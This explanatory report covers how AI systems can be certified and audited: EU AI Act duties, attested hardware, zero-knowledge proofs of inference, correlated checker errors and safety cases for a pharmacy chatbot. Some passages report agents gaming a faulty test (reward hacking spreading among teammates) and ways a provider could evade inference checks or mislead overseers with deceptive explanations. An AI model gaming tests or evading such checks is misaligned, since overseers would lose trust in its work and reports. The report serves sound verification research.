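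The law may require an explanation even when engineers could do without one. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, high-risk systems include many used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of these duties, partly because technical standards were late. The articles most relevant to explanations are Articles 13, 14 and 86, which the European Commission publishes in their amended form.

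| Article | What people must be able to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the system's output, and receive clear instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for regulated products) |
| 14, human oversight | Overseers can understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Same dates |
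| 86, explanation of decisions | People whom a decision seriously affects can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | 2 August 2026 |

The EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which already applies. Because Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

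A certificate could help a company meet part of Article 13, because the instructions have to state how accurate the system is and a proof could support that figure. Deployers would need to understand the statement, but the article doesn't require them to follow the proof. Recital 72, part of the Act's introduction, goes somewhat further and says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works, though that requires much less than a full account of the network.

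Article 14 is harder to satisfy with a certificate, because it concerns what overseers can do while the system is running. Proving that a stop button always works would help overseers with one of their tasks, but it wouldn't help them notice that a particular output looks odd. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a machine's verdict can't replace either person's confirmation. This requirement has exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

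A certificate is furthest from providing what Article 86 requires. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. A proof that the system is right in at least 95% of cases would not explain the refusal. A proof that the decision didn't depend on the applicant's sex would address one possible complaint, but would not give the reasons for the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

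Such an explanation could be short. Suppose the system scores applicants by income minus twice their debts, in thousands of euros, and requires a score of 30. Someone with an income of 40 and debts of 8 scores 24. The bank could explain that the debts were too high and that reducing them to 5 would have been enough. Running the system once more with debts of 5 would check this, and a verifier might confirm that any smaller debt would also pass. The applicant would get a readable reason that a machine had checked, and nobody would have read an explanation of the whole network.

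The Act also depends on someone being able to answer questions. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. During an inspection, its officials can ask staff for oral or written explanations. A company could hand over a certificate, but its staff would still have to explain what the certificate covers and why they chose its specification.

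### How well people read explanations

All these arguments assume that people who read an explanation learn something true from it. Experiments suggest that they often don't.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see its formula were less likely to correct it. The extra information may have distracted them from the apartment's unusual features. This counts against the argument that readers notice unforeseen dangers, although the participants were not experts and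 had only a short time for each apartment.

Explanations can also make people trust an AI system more when they shouldn't. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people answered questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was right.

A dishonest company could exploit this. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model that used race and gender to decide who should get bail. They then produced simple explanations that closely matched its decisions but referred only to other, correlated information. People with legal training were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that mentioned race and gender. Every reader could understand the misleading explanations,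 but even careful reading would not have revealed that the model used race and gender.

Specialists also make mistakes. Researchers often explain an image classifier by drawing a heatmap of the pixels that influenced its decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Some methods produced almost the same heatmaps as before, so the heatmaps couldn't have shown what the networks had learned. Researchers had been using these methods because the pictures looked sensible. A simple automatic test exposed a problem that human judgement had missed, and compact proofs later did the same for gaps in published explanations of small networks.

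Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias.

None of these experiments tested a skilled auditor who had weeks to examine a model and could run experiments on it. But they show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is true. The pneumonia researchers were in a better position because they read the actual rule that one of their models used and could compare it with their medical knowledge.

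### Whether there is anything people could read

The argument for human readers also requires that networks have explanations people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for a network's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

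They compare the strong form to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people are general-purpose explainers in a similar sense, and need only good notes, tools and patience to understand any other mind of the same class. The comparison makes the idea clearer but doesn't show that it is true, because explanation lacks the precise definition and proof that exist for computers.

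Chess provides some encouraging evidence that people can learn new concepts from a neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any person, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts. But they are among the best players in the world, and the study covered only a few of the program's concepts, so it doesn't show that people could learn all of them.

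Even if the strong form is true, it may not help with assurance, because it allows people as much time as they need. At 250 words a minute, reading a fifteen-million-word description of a model's features would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. One person could do it, but would probably not remember the first million words well enough to notice if the last million contradicted them. A team could divide up the reading, as mathematicians did with the classification of finite simple groups, but then no one person would have examined the whole description. The company might also have replaced the model before the reading was finished.

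The weak form is easier to believe but less useful, because the part nobody understands could include the dangerous behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision", and a guarantee requires a fine scale.

A complete explanation of a network would still leave out much of what people want assurance about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models, but only systems act in the world. A deployed system may call a model many times, give it tools, or combine it with other models, and its behavior can be hard to predict from an explanation of any one model.

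## Assembling a chain of trust for a deployed system

Suppose that a company sells pharmacies a chatbot and makes this claim about it:

this model will not recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day when an adult asks about doses

The claim depends on a chain of trust that runs from its wording to the chips in a data centre. Nobody can yet produce a certificate for such a claim about a large language model, but the table assumes the company has one.

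| Link | What could be wrong | Who or what checks it | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | 4 grams is too much for some adults, such as those with liver disease | Pharmacists and doctors | Their judgement |
| Specification | It counts only doses in milligrams, so "two tablets every four hours" passes | People who can read the formal statement | Their reading of it and of the definitions it uses |
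| Explanation or certificate | The argument contains a false step | The checker | Nothing more, if the checker is sound |
| Checker | A bug lets a false proof through | Other checkers, or a proof that the checker is sound | The logic, the compiler and the machine that ran the check |
| Exact weights | The company certified one model and runs another | Hashes, with attested hardware or a proof for each reply | The chip's maker, or the cryptography |
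| Hardware and software | Rounding, a bug or a new system prompt changes the replies | Attestation, tests and proofs about the software | The processor, and whatever the attestation leaves out |
| Later updates | Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves | A new check before each release | Whoever decides what counts as an update |

A paracetamol tablet usually contains 500 milligrams, so two every four hours comes to 12 tablets, or 6 grams, a day. For a claim this simple, the company could instead have an ordinary program block any reply over the limit. But a program that can't work out a dose given in tablets would miss this reply too, so the company would still have to get most of the links in the chain right.

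One broken link is enough to make the claim unreliable. If each of the seven links has a 1% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one is broken could be as high as 7%. A perfect checker would lower that maximum only to 6%.

### Tying the certificate to the weights

A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, which it can identify by a *hash*, a short code computed from the weight file. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The company should also hash everything else that affects the replies, such as the system prompt, the number format and the sampling settings.

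A pharmacy's customers don't have the weights, however, and the company could hash the certified file while running a different one. *Attested hardware* addresses this. It runs software in an isolated area with encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip hashes the software that it loads and signs the result with a secret key from its manufacturer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such hardware as follows:

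1. An auditor loads encrypted test code and data into a protected machine, and the company loads its encrypted weights. Neither can read the other's files.
2. The machine runs the tests, then signs and publishes a statement that links the result to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the data.
3. When a customer starts a session, a protected machine loads the model, compares its hash with the published one, and stops if they differ.
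4. With each reply, the machine sends a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result.

The test code could also be a proof checker, so an auditor could confirm a certificate without seeing the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The researchers expect protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Their method can also show that a compressed model came from a particular original, but a certificate for the original wouldn't cover the compressed version.

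People who rely on an attestation must trust the hardware's manufacturer. A company can run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, which lets people choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, also warns that the protection works only if providers switch it on, and that professionals have audited little of the software involved.

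An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works correctly. Proofs about compiled programs can help show this. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a compiled Linux program on the x86 processors common in servers. Because the proof is about the machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. People still have to trust the formal description of the processor. A system that serves a large language model is also far more complicated than one program.

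### Proving that a model produced a reply

Cryptography can replace trust in a chip's manufacturer. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed model produced that reply, which also reveals nothing about the weights. This complements the certificate:

- Certificate: every reply that model h gives to an adult's question about doses meets the specification.
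- Zero-knowledge proof: this reply came from model h.

Together they show that a reply to such a question meets the specification. The zero-knowledge proof alone would be just as valid for a dangerous reply.

These proofs were recently far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU for a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Pogorelec reports FlashProve's costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg describes another system from the same month in *Sable* (2026).

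| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Computation compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
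| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads of FlashProve and Sable aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's is measured against a standard fast system and Sable's against its own system. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That price might be acceptable for medical advice but not for every conversation. Sable suits models with public weights, since about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal secret weights.

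Both systems replace the model's rounded arithmetic with whole numbers. Sable also works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, which makes the calculations fast but could let a dishonest company cheat. If the prime were 7, for example, the company could pass off 1 as the product of 3 and 5, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Sable prevents this by also proving that the numbers stay too small to wrap round.

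The whole-number model behaves slightly differently from the original. In Solberg's tests, its most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. According to Solberg, FlashProve's differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the company serves the original model, a proof about the whole-number version doesn't cover the replies customers receive. If it serves the whole-number version, the certificate and the proof can both cover exactly the calculation that runs, which avoids the rounding errors that can invalidate a neural-network verifier's results.

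What a proof covers also matters. Solberg reports that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default, and that a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. A customer could therefore receive a dose without the warning that followed it. Anthropic's team also used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

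*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking a random sample of the original model's computation, allowing for rounding, to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. By default, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. In a reply that gives a medication dose, changing a single "4" to an "8" could harm someone. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would still allow that change, while raising the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost about 6.6 times.

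### Checking again after an update

Fine-tuning gives the model new weights and therefore a new hash, so the old certificate no longer applies. The company can sometimes reuse the old proof strategy, as Gross and colleagues did with hundreds of small transformers, but only if the new model still follows roughly the same algorithm.

The company could also prove that the update changed little. Suppose the old certificate shows that, for every question it covers, the model's score for some safe reply is at least 2 higher than for any unsafe one. If a verifier proves that the update changes no score by more than 0.9, the safe reply still leads by at least

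2 − 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.2

and the claim holds for the new model. If scores can change by 1.2, the lead could disappear, and the company needs a new certificate.

Committing to the new weights takes comparatively little time. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes per model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving how a committed model performs on a test that an auditor chooses. Making the commitment takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. Proving the operations the system covers in a 512-token test took up to 131 seconds. An auditor could repeat such tests after every update, though they would only show how the model behaves on the inputs tested.

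### When two checkers fail together

At any link in the chain, two checkers may be better than one. Suppose that each misses an error once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both. The probability that both miss the error is then about

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

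which is a hundred times higher. (The chance that both fail for separate reasons adds less than one in a million.) If the shared cause affects every available checker, a third one barely improves the result. Requiring every checker to accept also increases false alarms. If each wrongly rejects one valid certificate in 100, two checkers could together reject up to two in 100.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on shared failures. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random tests and compared its results with those of a program that had already passed several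 million.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities often failed together, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied only one problem. They concluded that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, not that multiple versions are useless.

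Testing can't easily settle whether two good checkers are independent. To be 95% confident that both miss the same error less than once in a million times, testers would have to run about three million false claims through both checkers without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

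It is therefore better to find and remove specific shared causes of failure. This is why de Moura recommends running con-leche together with con-ron, which use different compilers. But adding proof checkers cannot make up for a mistake in the specification, because they would all check the same wrong statement. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in writing many versions of a program now that AI has made this cheap. If one AI model writes them all, its misunderstandings could be another shared cause of failure.

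### Shared errors among AI readers

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly reported a connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Both studies used questions with fixed answers, and AI readers may agree less often when they explain a network in their own words.

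In the Colombian study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. This suggests that auditors should investigate any objection from an AI reader instead of taking a vote. They would catch more errors but also get more false alarms.

AI readers can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so a certificate for the weights would need to cover everything agents might read.

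An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody gave a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it isn't clear how often AI auditors would copy one another. A simple precaution is to have each AI reader reach a verdict before it sees the others'. This prevents copying but not errors the models learned in training.

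### Putting the argument in writing

The links need an argument to connect them. In safety engineering, this argument is called an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if the claim is that a system is safe. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The practice began formally in the UK, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that its uses now include cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

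A safety case for the pharmacy chatbot might divide the claim about paracetamol like this:

- The specification rules out every dose that pharmacists consider too high. (Evidence: the pharmacists' review)
- Model h meets the specification. (Evidence: a certificate that two checkers accepted)
- The pharmacies run model h. (Evidence: attestations from the hardware)
- An altered model cannot replace it. (Evidence: a test in which the protected machine refused to load one)

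The certificate supports only the claim that model h meets the specification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition of a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". By that definition, people must be able to understand the argument, but its evidence can include a proof that nobody has read. But safety cases can also become long, because they cover individual components as well as the whole system.

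Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes as reasons that challenge a claim. For example, a customer might send the chatbot a photo of a packet of tablets, but the specification covers only text. The company could remove this doubt by blocking photos, or narrow its claim. *Eliminative argumentation* builds a case by listing such doubts and trying to eliminate each one.

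Machines can check some of the argument. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), existing tools mainly check its structure, such as whether every claim leads to evidence. Some researchers also translate the claims into logic to find contradictions. A program could detect, for instance, that the certificate and the attestation contain different hashes. It would be much harder for it to judge whether the pharmacists' review was thorough.

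Language models can also suggest defeaters, but the taxonomy describes their coverage as limited and still dependent on human judgement. In late 2025, *LLMs as Judges* set out to automate the review of a complete case, and reported that no existing approach based on language models had tried to do so. An AI reviewer might help by raising doubts for people to investigate, but if its approval counts as evidence, the reviewer becomes another link that needs checking.

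### Who would do the audit

Auditing the paracetamol claim would require pharmacists, specialists in formal specifications and security experts who can examine the hardware and software. At the end of 2026, most checks of this kind depend on AI companies and the outsiders they choose to give access to.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each committed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

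These commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors' work. They also don't specify what evidence the auditors should examine. The evidence auditors need would depend on their access. An auditor with the weights, the full prompts and the random numbers used for sampling could check a model's replies by rerunning the model, without a zero-knowledge proof. An auditor with only an ordinary customer's access would need an attestation or a proof to know which model had answered.
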